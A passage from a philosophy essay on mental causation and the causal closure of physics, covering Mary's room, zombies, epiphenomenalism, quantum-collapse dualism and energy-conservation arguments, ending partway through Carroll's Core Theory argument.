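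He illustrates the distinction with a light switch. Someone flips the switch quickly and the light comes on. The quick flip was enough to turn on the light, but a slow flip would also have worked, so only the flip itself made the difference. Nobody would say that the flip and the quick flip were two causes of the light coming on.

Menzies considers the objection that the property of being in either N1 or N2 passes the test whenever the desire does. If that property is physical, the movement has a physical difference-making cause and closure survives. Menzies replies that a combination of physical properties need not itself be physical, especially if those properties are very different from one another.

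Menzies's answer is less convincing in the case he relies on. In Andersen's monkeys, each intention went with a fairly simple physical property, a pattern of average firing rates across a group of neurons. If a different sequence of firings with the same average would have produced the same movement, then the average rate makes the difference, not the exact sequence. A creature with another kind of brain could have the same intention without those rates, but his test covers only the situations closest to the actual one, in which the monkey still has a monkey's brain. The example shows that the exact neural state is too specific to be the cause, but not that every physical property is.

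*Contrastive mental causation* tries to keep both closure and the mental cause. It treats a causal claim as a comparison with particular alternatives, which need not include everything that could have happened. The desire, as opposed to no desire, caused the arm to move. N1, as opposed to a resting state of the same neurons, also caused it to move. N2 is not one of the alternatives in the second comparison, so the fact that N2 would also have moved the arm does not count against N1 as a cause. The drawback is that whether N1 caused the movement no longer has a single answer, because it depends on the comparison the speaker has in mind.

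### Strong closure

All these replies assume that closure allows a mental cause alongside a sufficient physical one. Gibb questions this in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Problem of Strong Closure*. Philosophers usually defend closure on the grounds that many cases confirm it and none conflict with it. Some have recently offered stronger arguments, but Gibb contends that these, if successful, establish a far stronger principle than closure.

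Someone might argue for closure on the grounds that a body's motion changes only when something exchanges energy or momentum with it, and that only physical things can do so. That argument would establish something like Montero's strong causal closure, which excludes even redundant non-physical causes. It would follow directly that thirst, if it is not physical, does not affect the arm. Kim's steps about overdetermination and exclusion would then be unnecessary, and Bennett's test would no longer help.

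Non-reductive physicalists can respond by counting thirst as physical in a broad sense. If "physical" means "not fundamentally mental", as Montero proposed, thirst qualifies because it depends wholly on nerve cells, even though it is not identical to any particular arrangement of them. Thirst can then move the arm without violating the stronger principle. But if "physical" covers only things that exchange energy and momentum, they have to explain how thirst can exchange energy and momentum without being a brain state, or reject the stronger argument for closure.

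## Consciousness if physics is closed, from 1982

Kim identified beliefs and desires with physical states, but he could not do the same for the way things feel. Two thought experiments have led many other philosophers to see experience as the hardest case for physicalism. Frank Jackson published one in 1982, and David Chalmers made the other famous in 1996. If either argument works, the physical facts leave out what thirst feels like. If physics is also closed, it is hard to see how that feeling could move an arm, or even lead anyone to mention it.

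### Mary's room

Jackson calls himself a "qualia freak" in the extract from his paper that Frankish reprints in *Consciousness*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, and Jackson thought that no amount of physical information captures the hurtfulness of a pain or the smell of a rose. He found this obvious but knew that many people did not, so he looked for an argument with premises they would accept.

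One of Jackson's examples is Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. If someone shuffles them while he isn't looking, he sorts them into the same two groups again. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees only red. His visual system separates two bands of red light as sharply as other people's separates yellow from blue. Physiologists could discover all of this, but Jackson thought they would still not know what Fred's extra colour looks like.

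His better-known example is Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned about the world from a black-and-white television. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, she knows everything in "completed physics, chemistry, and neurophysiology", and all the causal and functional facts that follow from it. The Information Philosopher's *Frank Jackson* quotes a passage in which she even knows how light from the sky acts on the retina and nervous system to make someone say "The sky is blue". Jackson therefore takes closure for granted, since Mary can fully explain what people say about colours before she has seen any.

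One day Mary leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argues as follows:

1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision.
2. On her release, she learns a new fact, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.

Broad's archangel, who could not work out the smell of ammonia from the structure of its atoms, was in much the same position as Mary, but Mary has had more attention. *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, puts the number of published papers about what she knew at more than a thousand.

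### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a creature that matches a conscious person molecule for molecule but has no experience. It drinks when its body lacks water and complains of thirst, but feels nothing. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, states the argument in its simplest form:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
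3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

Zombies are conceivable if the idea of them contains no contradiction, even on careful reflection. They are metaphysically possible if they could have existed, perhaps in a universe with other laws. Chalmers does not think they exist in ours. The third premise follows from what physicalism means. A zombie world would copy every physical fact about our world and add nothing, yet it would differ from ours, so the physical facts would not fix all the facts. Chalmers borrows an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If God could have created a zombie world, then God had more work to do after creating all the physical processes in our world.

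Zombies as philosophers usually describe them also require closure. Suppose Descartes was right that an immaterial soul helps to move the arm. Without the soul, either the arm stays still and the creature no longer matches the person physically, or the arm moves with part of its cause missing. A creature without experience can talk and drink from the same causes as a person only if physical causes are enough to produce everything the person does.

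The zombie argument against physicalism does not require closure. An interactionist can use it too, as long as the zombie world may contain movements without sufficient causes. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers first rejects physicalism, then adds closure as a separate premise to reject interactionism. He concludes from the argument and closure together that experience arises from brain activity through special laws of nature.

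### How physicalists answer

Some physicalists, including Daniel Dennett and David Lewis, deny that zombies are conceivable. They hold that explaining how a person tells colours apart, remembers them, reports them and reacts to them explains everything about colour experience. On this view, Mary gains an ability when she leaves her room, such as recognising red by sight or imagining it, rather than learning a fact. Nobody expects physics lectures to provide such abilities. Dennett compares people who believe in a further problem to vitalists, who might have insisted that life remained unexplained after biologists had accounted for growth and reproduction.

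Chalmers replies that the vitalists had a different doubt, about whether physical processes could make a body grow and reproduce, and that it ended once biologists showed how. Broad, for example, thought that being alive just means behaving in certain ways. But explaining behaviour seems to leave open why any of it feels like something. Chalmers reports that almost a third of people accept Dennett's kind of view and do not change their minds, and he thinks the dispute comes down to conflicting intuitions that argument cannot settle.

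Other physicalists, including Papineau, accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. People could once conceive of water without H₂O, but water is H₂O, so there could not have been one without the other. Similarly, the feeling of thirst might be a brain state even though nobody can discover this just by thinking about them. On this view, Mary learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows that a glass contains H₂O and discovers that it contains water.

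Chalmers objects that identifying a feeling with a brain state is unlike identifying water with H₂O. From a complete physical description of the world, Mary could work out which liquid fills the oceans and falls as rain, and therefore that water is H₂O, but she could not deduce that a certain brain state feels like thirst. The physicalist has to accept that link as a basic principle that nothing else explains, and elsewhere in science such principles are laws connecting two different things. Chalmers suspects that philosophers call this one an identity mainly to save physicalism. But closure gives them a better reason, because if the feeling of thirst is a brain state, it can move the arm without being a second cause.

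Other physicalists expect the gap between brain and experience to close as science advances. Thomas Nagel suggested that we may be like early Greek philosophers trying to understand that matter is energy. Chalmers answers that any physics describes structure and how it changes over time. He argues that we can deduce only more structure and change from such descriptions, so new particles or fields would not close the gap.

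The physicist Sean Carroll responds to the zombie argument in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* by pointing out that we can also try to conceive of a purely physical world whose inhabitants are conscious. If that is conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then the right physical arrangement can be enough for consciousness, and a zombie with that arrangement is impossible. Carroll does not expect this to convert anyone. It shows that people judge zombies conceivable only if they have already judged physical consciousness inconceivable, so the thought experiment cannot settle the matter by itself.

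Jackson later changed his mind, writing in *Postscript on Qualia* that his old arguments give no reason to think Mary learns anything new about how things are. He had realised that, on his earlier view, her first experience of red could not have made her exclaim at it.

### What people say about experience

This difficulty affects every epiphenomenalist. James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that if Huxley was right, a physiologist who knew enough about Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings could explain every mark and erasure in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without acknowledging that Shakespeare had any thoughts.

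If experience has no physical effects, then when someone says "I am experiencing red now", the experience of red does nothing to produce the words. A zombie would say the same thing, and its words would have the same physical causes. Many philosophers think that a belief counts as knowledge only if what it is about helped to cause it. On that assumption, if beliefs are physical states, nobody knows that they are conscious.

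Chalmers replies that people are so close to their experiences that they don't need a causal link to know about them. A red experience is part of the belief that one is having it, much as a quotation contains the words it repeats. The zombie has no such experience, so its belief is different even though it utters the same sentence. Chalmers grants that a listener has no better reason to think the speaker is conscious than to think the zombie is, but he says the speaker's own reason comes from the experience and not from the report.

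Chalmers finds another feature of epiphenomenalism harder to explain. If separate laws of nature link experiences to brain states, those laws could have been different while the physical world stayed the same. People might then have felt bliss while saying they were in agony. It therefore seems lucky that our reports match our experiences, and he accepts that epiphenomenalists have a significant burden of proof here.

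*In Defence of Interactionism* (Koksvik 2006) argues that if epiphenomenalism is true, our experiences play no part in justifying our judgements about them, a consequence Koksvik finds incredible. Chalmers's reply may meet this objection for beliefs, since it makes the experience part of the belief. It does not help with speech and writing, because if epiphenomenalism is true, Chalmers would have typed the zombie argument even if he had felt nothing.

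Carroll concludes that the zombie argument undermines itself. People believe they have experiences because they look inwards and find them. A zombie would report doing the same. So unless people's thoughts have nothing to do with what happens in their brains, the existence of zombies would show that looking inwards is unreliable. But philosophers doubted physicalism because of what they found by looking inwards. Carroll compares a person, on this view, to "a zombie carrying around a sealed box labeled 'mental stuff'".

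Chalmers can answer that people have evidence zombies lack, namely the experiences themselves, so a method that misleads zombies need not mislead us. This answer is consistent, but it means that the evidence has never helped produce any written argument. An epiphenomenalist who tries to persuade others therefore has to hope that their words are correct even though the evidence had no influence on what they wrote.

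Scientific theories of consciousness can run into a related problem. In *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025) object to theories that tie consciousness to an internal structure that makes no difference to how the system behaves. They propose modelling a brain's large-scale states as causes that act on its parts, without adding any force to physics. They leave open what to say about felt qualities considered on their own, so their model does not settle whether the redness of red affects what people say about it.

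The physicist Avshalom Elitzur agreed that the reports create a conflict, but he rejected closure. In a 1989 paper he argued that people's talk about consciousness shows that the physical explanation of behaviour is incomplete. Many people are baffled by experience and say that the redness they see seems to be something more than any brain process. Saying so is physical behaviour. If experience really is something more, and if it is the reason they say so, then something non-physical has changed how their tongues and pens move. Physics that leaves it out must then be wrong about those movements and needs revision. In 2009 Elitzur described himself as a reluctant dualist, because he saw how much of physics this conclusion puts at risk.

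Elitzur's argument is effective against an epiphenomenalist, who agrees that experience is non-physical but has to treat true reports of it as a coincidence. It has less force against a physicalist. If experience is a brain process, it can physically cause people's bafflement about it, and the way the brain represents its own states might explain why people mistake experience for something non-physical. Chalmers calls finding such an explanation the "meta-problem" of consciousness. Neuroscientists would show Elitzur's conclusion to be false if they traced every step from the retina to the words "this redness can't be physical", but nobody has done so yet.

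### Why burns hurt

William James thought that feelings must have effects because harmful things generally feel unpleasant and beneficial things pleasant. Burns, wounds, suffocation and hunger are unpleasant, for example, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Herbert Spencer had explained this pattern by natural selection. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and soon drown. But this explanation works only if the enjoyment affects what the animal does. If feelings have no effects, burns could feel pleasant and breathing painful, and animals would behave and survive exactly as they do now.

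Some harmful experiences, such as drunkenness, are exceptions because many people enjoy them. James thought these were too rare or inessential for selection to have acted on them. He cited the physiologist Adolf Fick's remark that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now be born hating it or able to drink it safely. James also noticed that consciousness is most intense when a person hesitates, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when an action becomes a habit. He suggested that a complex brain is so finely balanced that it might do almost anything, and that consciousness makes it more likely to do what its owner needs.

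Jackson gave the usual reply in 1982, which is that evolution produces by-products as well as useful traits. The weight of a polar bear's coat is a disadvantage, but a coat thick enough to be warm is bound to be heavy. Feelings could similarly be by-products of brain states that evolution selected for other reasons.

Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, answers that James knew about by-products and had sensible ways of recognising them. James thought the paralysing fear of heights was a by-product, because it varies greatly between people and does more harm than good. Basic pains and pleasures are different, because almost everyone finds a broken limb worse than a pulled hair, and more harmful injuries are roughly the more painful ones. Particular needs also come with their own feelings, so people short of water want to drink and people short of salt crave salt.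 Klein argues that biologists treat this kind of complexity and precision as a sign of selection, as they do with a flower whose parts have exactly the right shape and weight to swing up and dust an insect with pollen. Feelings could not have been selected if they had no effects.

An epiphenomenalist can explain some of this precision. If a law of nature makes stronger alarm signals in the brain produce stronger feelings, then pain will increase with harm, and selection needs to act only on the signals. But the law does not explain why those feelings are bad rather than good, so that part of the fit remains a coincidence, like the match between experiences and reports.

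James's argument also assumes, without saying so, that pain by its nature makes creatures avoid its source. Suppose instead that feelings had effects, but that agony made animals approach things and delight made them flee. Selection would then have attached agony to food and delight to fire, and animals would have survived just as well. So to explain why burns hurt, it is not enough that pain has some effect. An identity theorist who also defines pain as what makes creatures avoid its source gets James's assumption without giving up closure, while a dualist has to add it.

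### Russellian monism

Experience could have effects without breaking closure if it were part of the physical causes themselves. This idea comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell observed that physics describes things by their relations to one another and to us. Mass, for example, is whatever makes a body resist acceleration, and charge is whatever makes particles attract or repel one another in certain ways. Physics does not describe what in a particle produces these effects.

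Russellian monists suggest that experience could fill this gap. One version, panpsychism, holds that the inner nature of mass or charge is itself a very simple kind of experience. Another holds that it consists of properties that are not themselves conscious but produce consciousness in the right combinations. Chalmers calls these properties protophenomenal. Either way, the equations of physics stay the same, and closure still holds. When electrical forces make a nerve cell fire, the nature behind those forces causes the firing, and that nature either is experience or gives rise to it.

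The view also explains why zombies seem conceivable. When people imagine a zombie, they imagine something with the same structure and behaviour as a person but leave out the inner natures, because physics does not describe them. A complete physical copy would include those natures and would be conscious. The main difficulty, known as the combination problem, is that nobody has explained how the tiny experiences of billions of particles could add up to one person's thirst.

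Even if they do add up, it is doubtful whether the thirst moves the arm because of how it feels. If charge had a different inner nature but particles attracted and repelled one another exactly as they do now, the arm would move in the same way, though the feeling would be different or absent. A chess piece has to be made of something, but the game does not depend on which material it is. Likewise, the feeling is part of what produces the movement, but a different feeling in its place would not change what anyone did.

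In 1996, Chalmers argued that one can always subtract the felt aspect from the causal story and still have a complete account of what happens. He applied the point to interactionism as well as to the Russellian view. As Braddock notes in *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, Chalmers himself explains behaviour by the "direct availability for global control" of information, where one might have expected him to appeal to experience. Carroll has a related objection to any view on which physical states determine mental ones. If a physical state P always brings about a mental state M, and M always leads to behaviour B, then one can shorten P → M → B to P → B without changing any prediction.

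Carroll's point concerns prediction, and a Russellian can reply that leaving M out of a formula does not remove it from the world. The chess piece is a harder problem. Russellian monists could solve it by holding that feelings necessarily have the effects they do. Hedda Hassel Mørch argued along these lines in 2018, using James's argument as support. If pain by its nature makes its subject try to avoid it, nothing could feel like pain and have the effects of pleasure. Experience would then have effects because of how it feels. This is a demanding view, however, because the powers of a person's pain would have to come from whatever the electrons in the brain feel, and nobody can say what an electron's feelings would incline it to do.

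### Consciousness and quantum collapse

Other philosophers reject closure and look for a place where physics might leave room for the mind. Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, which can put it in a superposition of several states, such as being in two places. In the textbook version, the wave function changes smoothly and predictably until someone makes a measurement, when it collapses at random into a single definite state. The smooth change follows the Schrödinger equation and tends to produce more superpositions. If the wave function assigns the number ψ to an outcome, the probability of that outcome is |ψ|² (the Born rule).

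Physicists do not agree on what counts as a measurement. Eugene Wigner suggested in 1961 that consciousness causes the collapse, and Chalmers described in 2002 how this might work. Suppose an electron is in a superposition of two positions, and a lamp shines red if a detector finds it on the left and green if it finds it on the right. According to the Schrödinger equation, the lamp enters a superposition of red and green, and the brain of anyone who looks then enters a superposition too. If experiences cannot be in superpositions, that person must see either red or green, and the brain, the lamp and the electron take on the matching states.

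Chalmers notes the irony that many philosophers reject interactionism because they think physics excludes it, while many physicists reject the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which consciousness causes collapse because it is dualistic. In some other interpretations, collapses happen at random without any observer, and in others they never happen.

Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen later worked out the proposal in more detail and found that its simplest form cannot be true. The reason is the quantum Zeno effect, by which frequent measurement stops a system from changing. Suppose a system would move from state A to state B over one second if left alone. It does so by way of superpositions in which the share of B grows very slowly at first. If a measurement takes place early on, the system almost certainly collapses back to A and has to start again. With N evenly spaced measurements,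 the probability of finding it in A every time is

[cos²(90°/N)]^N

For 10 measurements this is about 78 per cent, for 100 it is about 98 per cent, and as N grows it approaches certainty.

If conscious states can never be in a superposition, then consciousness acts like a measurement that never stops. To wake from dreamless sleep, a brain would have to pass through a superposition of unconscious and conscious states. Each time such a superposition began to form, it would collapse back to the unconscious state, so the sleeper would never wake. For the same reason, consciousness could never have appeared in a universe that began without it.

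Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow conscious states to enter superpositions but make those superpositions unstable. They combine a mathematical theory of collapse with integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how far a system's parts work together as a whole. The more two superposed states differ in consciousness, the faster the superposition tends to collapse. Superpositions of states that differ only slightly can then last long enough for a sleeper to wake. Experimenters could in principle test versions of the theory, because it predicts when collapses occur. They would build quantum computers with the right internal organisation and check how long their superpositions last. Chalmers and McQueen present the proposal as a research programme, not an established theory.

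If the dualist version of the theory were true, closure would be false, because whether a collapse occurs would depend partly on consciousness, which would not be physical. But consciousness would still have very little influence on what people do, because the Born rule would set the probability of each outcome. Chalmers left open whether such a view gives consciousness the role people expect it to have.

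Carroll writes that if a feeling could change the odds of a quantum outcome, the probability would be some function f(ψ, M) instead of |ψ|², where M is a mental property of the situation. He does not think this is impossible, but he calls it a wild modification of physics and asks its defenders to specify what M is, how it changes over time and what the function is. So far no collapse theory has done this, and doing so would not by itself explain why thirst should favour drinking.

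### Saad's delegated causes

Bradford Saad tries to give experience real effects that no experiment could detect. Saad (2025), in *A dualist theory of experience*, is unimpressed by the evidence for closure, but he asks what form dualism should take if future evidence for it turned out to be perfect. He sets a dualist theory five conditions:

1. Experiences cause physical events.
2. No experiment in physics or neuroscience could observe a breach of closure.
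3. Experiences do not routinely overdetermine their effects along with physical causes.
4. Simple basic laws settle which physical states produce which experiences.
5. Two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences.

For the last condition he relies on an argument by Chalmers, in which a person's brain cells are replaced one by one with silicon parts that do the same job. If the person's experience of red slowly faded or turned into blue, they would not notice, because everything that produces noticing and reporting would work as before. But it is hard to believe that a clear-headed person paying close attention could miss such a change.

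Saad starts from a theory that Adam Pautz described without endorsing. In this theory, each kind of experience has a set of causal powers. Pain, to simplify, has the power to cause wincing. By a law of nature, if a physical property has all the powers of an experience, then anything with that property also has the experience. A brain state that can cause wincing therefore comes with pain. This resembles Shoemaker's account of mental properties as subsets of physical powers, except that here the experience and the physical property are separate and a law connects them. The theory meets every condition but the third, because the pain and the brain state each cause the wince.

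To avoid this, Saad adds a second law. When an experience and a physical state have matching powers, only the experience causes the effect. He compares them to a major and a sergeant who both order their troops to advance. The troops obey the major, and the sergeant's order has no effect, though it would have been enough if the major had been silent. Saad calls the theory delegatory dualism because physical states delegate their causal work to experiences.

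Of the four claims that cannot all be true, Saad replaces only the third, closure, with the weaker claim that no breach of it is observable. This change depends on a distinction between guaranteeing an effect and causing it. Given all the laws, the brain state still guarantees the wince, so a physiologist would see exactly what closure predicts. But the brain state causes the wince only through the pain, so at the moment of the pain the wince has no sufficient physical cause.

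Saad may seem to have designed the laws to hide the mind's influence, since conscious brains and unconscious matter would follow different causal laws yet appear to obey the same physics. Saad replies that the law attaching experiences to physical states with the same powers is there to explain who feels what, and that the hidden influence follows from it. This is a fair defence of that law. The law of delegation has less support, since no experiment could distinguish the theory with it from the theory without it. Its only purpose is to prevent overdetermination, so anyone who accepts that behaviour can regularly have both a mental and a physical cause, each sufficient, has no reason to adopt it.

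In this theory, people report a pain because of the pain, which is an improvement on epiphenomenalism. But if the laws that produce experience had not existed, the brain state alone would have caused the same report, just as the sergeant's order alone would have moved the troops. Much of Carroll's complaint therefore still applies, because a zombie would say everything that a person says.

Saad's first law also partly answers James. If pain by its nature has the power to make creatures avoid things, then it will occur in exactly those brain states that make animals pull away from fire. But Saad deliberately leaves open which experiences have which powers. A version of his theory in which animals feel agony when they eat, because agony has the power to make them eat, would still meet all five of his conditions.

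## Does physics establish closure? Conservation laws and quantum fields, from 2000

Saad designed his theory for a future in which the evidence for closure is perfect. Many philosophers think physics already provides strong evidence. Some argue that a non-physical mind would break the law of conservation of energy. Others argue that physicists now know every particle and force that makes a difference inside a brain.

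### The energy objection

Daniel Dennett gave a popular version of the energy argument in 1991. He argued that anything that changes the path of a particle in the brain must supply energy, and a non-physical mind has no physical energy to supply. The energy would have to come from nowhere, as in a perpetual motion machine. Dennett remarked that many people regard this as "the inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism" (quoted in Pitts 2019, *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*). The philosopher Mario Bunge had warned in 1980 that physics, chemistry, biology and economics would collapse if minds could create energy.

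Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, state the argument more carefully:

1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, brains would not conserve energy.
2. Brains conserve energy.
3. So non-physical minds do not influence brains.

Other versions concern the total energy of the universe, but cosmologists doubt that this total can be defined. A brain takes in energy and gives off heat, so its energy is not constant. The second premise means that any change in the brain's energy equals the net amount that flows across its boundary.

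Many dualists have tried to show that the first premise is false. Cucu and Pitts think physics supports it and that the second premise is the weak point.

### When energy stays constant

A short calculation shows what conservation depends on. Suppose that a particle of mass m moves along a line, with position x, velocity v and acceleration a. Its potential energy V depends on where it is and perhaps also on the time t. Its total energy is

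E = ½mv² + V(x,t)

and this changes at the rate

dE/dt = v(ma + ∂V/∂x) + ∂V/∂t

Here ∂V/∂x is how steeply the potential changes from place to place at one moment, and ∂V/∂t is how fast it changes over time at one place. The force on the particle is −∂V/∂x, so Newton's second law makes the bracket zero. That leaves

dE/dt = ∂V/∂t

The particle's energy stays constant if the potential at each place doesn't change over time, but it generally changes if something makes the potential vary.

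Pitts uses the example of gravity that changes in strength. A weight on a shelf has potential energy equal to its mass times its height times g, the acceleration due to gravity. If g rose from 9.8 to 9.9 metres per second squared, a one-kilogram weight 10 metres up would gain one joule without moving. He suggests that interactionists should think of the mind as similar to g, in that it would affect the motion of matter without having any energy of its own.

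### Noether's theorem

The German mathematician Emmy Noether published a far more general result in 1918. Her first theorem applies to theories that obey the principle of least action, which determines what a system does by comparing a quantity called the action across everything it might do. The fundamental theories of classical physics all have this form. In such a theory, energy is constant if the laws are the same at all times, momentum is constant if they are the same at all places, and angular momentum is constant if they are the same in all directions. Noether also proved the converse, that these quantities are constant only if the laws have the matching uniformity.

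Modern physics describes matter by fields, which have values at every point of space, and conservation then holds in each region separately. Cucu and Pitts compare energy to the people in a room. If nobody is born and nobody dies, the number of people changes only when someone comes in or goes out through a door. Nobody vanishes from one room and appears in another. The equation for energy is

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0

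where ρ is the amount of energy per unit of volume, J is the flow of energy, and ∇·J is the rate at which energy flows away from a point. If a mind added energy at some point, the right-hand side would be the rate of that addition instead of zero. It would still be zero everywhere else. Conservation could therefore fail slightly inside brains and hold exactly in refrigerators and stars, so Bunge's fear of a general collapse is unfounded.

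Local conservation also defeats several attempts to reconcile interactionism with physics. C. J. Ducasse suggested in 1960 that energy might vanish at one place and appear in the same amount at another, but local conservation requires energy to pass through the space between. E. J. Lowe suggested in 1992 that the mind might slightly alter physical constants, such as the electric charge of the electron. Cucu and Pitts calculate the effect for a simple field and find that energy changes wherever the "constant" varies over time, just as energy changes when g varies. W. D. Hart proposed that physical energy turns into psychic energy at a fixed rate. Cucu and Pitts ask what change in a belief or desire would balance the kinetic energy of a one-gram mass moving at 2 metres per second, and see no way to answer.

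They conclude that interactionists should accept that brains do not conserve energy. A soul would act only in one person's brain and only during that person's life. The laws that govern matter would therefore vary with time and place, and by the converse of Noether's theorem, energy and momentum would not be conserved where the soul acts.

This reasoning works for a soul that acts independently of physical conditions, but not for every mental force. Suppose it is a law that a force acts wherever matter is arranged as it is in a thirsty brain. The force would occur only in brains, but the law would be the same at all times and places. If the force's potential depended only on the distances between particles, total energy and momentum would stay constant. The lawful mental forces proposed in the nineteenth century were of this kind, and Broad's emergent forces could be too. Pitts objects that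 a recent defender of such forces has not supplied the mathematics. Local conservation is harder to satisfy, because a force that responds instantly to the arrangement of a whole brain would move energy between distant particles without the energy crossing the space between them.

### The charge of circularity

The second premise of the energy objection is that brains conserve energy. Given Noether's theorem and its converse, this is nearly the same as the objection's conclusion, that no changing influence from outside physics acts on brains. Pitts therefore accuses Dennett and others of assuming what they set out to prove. Steam engines and chemical reactions provide good evidence of conservation, but Descartes would have expected conservation there too, since he did not think that souls act on such systems.

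Martin Knutzen and Christian Crusius gave much the same reply to Leibniz in the eighteenth century, although Pitts notes elsewhere that nobody had worked it out in full mathematical detail. Jeremy Butterfield, a philosopher of physics who is not a dualist, also called the traditional argument flawed. He pointed out in 1997 that gains or losses of energy in the brain might be too small to measure.

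Dennett's argument is circular if it is meant to follow from physics alone, without evidence about brains. A more modest argument is not circular. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford admitted he could not be certain that conservation holds in the brain, but he saw no more reason to expect an exception there than when something crosses the equator. Scientists constantly extend laws in this way to places where nobody has tested them.

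Pitts (2020), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, compares Clifford to the drunkard who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Pitts thinks a brain is a sensible place to look for an exception because there are serious arguments that minds are not physical, whereas the equator is an arbitrary line. But the best-known of those arguments, about Mary and zombies, are meant to show that experience is not physical. Both are compatible with closure, so they give little reason to expect experience to move matter. Elitzur's argument from what people say about experience does give a reason to expect this, but a physicalist can explain those reports in another way. Clifford's argument therefore still has some force, although evidence from brains would be much better.

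### General relativity

Physicists have long disagreed about whether gravitational energy has a definite location in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and many conclude that the theory has no true local law of energy conservation. Ulrich Mohrhoff and Robin Collins separately argued that this helps dualists, because a mind that acted on matter would then not be breaking such a law. Pitts reached the opposite conclusion after taking up Carroll's challenge to believers in souls to say what term they would add to the equation for the electron.

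In earlier theories, one can add an outside influence to the equations and work out what matter does. Energy is then no longer conserved, but the equations still have solutions. Einstein's equations are less flexible because they relate the curvature of space and time to the energy and momentum of matter, and the curvature automatically satisfies four conditions called the Bianchi identities. Matter must therefore satisfy matching conditions, which an arbitrary outside influence would generally violate.

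Pitts first considers the simplest case, in which a single number Ψ at each point represents the mind's influence. The equations then require

(δS/δΨ) ∂Ψ = 0

The first factor measures how the action S changes when Ψ changes, and the second measures how Ψ varies across space and time. One of them must be zero. If Ψ doesn't vary, it has the same value in a brain, on Mars and before the first animals, so for a human mind it must be zero everywhere. If the first factor is zero, Ψ or matter must obey an extra law. In one of Pitts's examples, that law is a wave equation for Ψ. If Ψ was zero before there were minds, it stays zero, so the mind can never act.

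Two, three or four numbers at each point lead to similar trouble. With about five or more, there are more unknowns than conditions, and the mind could probably act freely. Pitts calls this way of counting "crude and merely plausible". He adds that a God who wanted souls to act could give them enough numbers, while evolution without God might not, so the difficulty is worse for atheist dualists. In the abstract of *On Two Slights to Noether's First Theorem* (2022), Pitts says that people's broader views of the world tend to outweigh this difficulty. The result constrains simple forms of interactionism, but nobody knows how many numbers a mind's influence would need, and Pitts's calculation leaves out quantum mechanics.

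### Gibb's missing premises

Papineau first thought that closure would follow from the conservation laws alone. He later added evidence that there is no special mental energy, because conservation by itself would allow it. Gibb, who objects that this is still not enough, argues that Papineau needs all four of these premises:

1. Every physical system conserves energy and momentum, or is part of a larger system that does.
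2. There is no non-physical energy.
3. Nothing can redistribute energy or momentum without supplying some.
4. Something non-physical could help to determine a physical effect only by changing the amount of energy or momentum in a system, or by redistributing it.

Broad suggested that the mind directs energy without supplying any, which conflicts with the third premise. Cucu and Pitts's account of conservation makes his suggestion harder to defend, because if the first premise means local conservation and the principle of least action holds, a mind that steered energy around the brain at will would violate the first premise too.

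The fourth premise is more doubtful. In Boussinesq's example, the will could choose when a particle slides off a dome without changing the energy or exerting a force. Gibb also discusses a proposal by Lowe, which starts from the branching tree of earlier nerve events we would find if we traced an arm movement back through the nervous system. Lowe thinks it would look like a remarkable coincidence that so many independent events led to one useful movement. He holds that a mental event explains why they led to it, without acting on any of them.

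Lowe's proposal does not clearly threaten closure. If every nerve event in the tree has a sufficient physical cause, then the movement has one too, whatever explains the apparent coincidence. If the mental event changes what the person does, then at least one nerve event must differ from what its physical causes would have produced on their own, and it is hard to see how the mind could arrange that without acting on that nerve event. Gibb rejects the fourth premise on other grounds, proposing a model in which mental events remove obstacles to physical causes.

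### How small a push would be enough

The measurements that Atwater and Benedict made on people in a sealed chamber do provide evidence from living bodies, but the relevant energies are extremely small. A nerve cell fires when its ion channels open, and surrounding molecules constantly jostle each channel. The typical energy of this jostling is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, which at 310 degrees above absolute zero (body temperature) is

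1.4 × 10⁻²³ × 310 ≈ 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A push much weaker than this would usually make no noticeable difference to a channel, but one several times stronger could often decide whether the channel opens. The chamber could have missed 9,600 joules a day, which is more than 10²⁴ times this energy.

The chamber would not have detected even a mind that acted on the brain constantly. Suppose the mind added ten times the thermal energy to each of a million channels in each of 100 billion nerve cells every second. Over a day it would add about 350 joules, less than a twentieth of the 9,600 joules.

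A better approach is to ask what a mind would have to do to particular parts of a nerve cell. Pitts quotes work by Wilson, who estimated the smallest disturbance that could open sodium channels, trigger the release of the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, or affect the channels that respond to those chemicals. Each disturbance had to be significantly larger than quantum uncertainty allows. If Wilson is right, a mind could not influence behaviour without breaking known laws. Experimenters can use his estimates to judge roughly how large an effect to look for, but the estimates do not show that the effect never occurs.

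### Carroll's argument from the Core Theory

Carroll approaches the question from particle physics. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists already know all the basic laws that matter for everyday life. These laws make up the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. He does not claim that physics is nearly finished. Nobody knows what dark matter is, for example, and the Core Theory does not cover the centre of a black hole. His argument has six steps:

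1. The basic laws behind everyday events take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of this kind, and it agrees with all known experiments in the everyday range.
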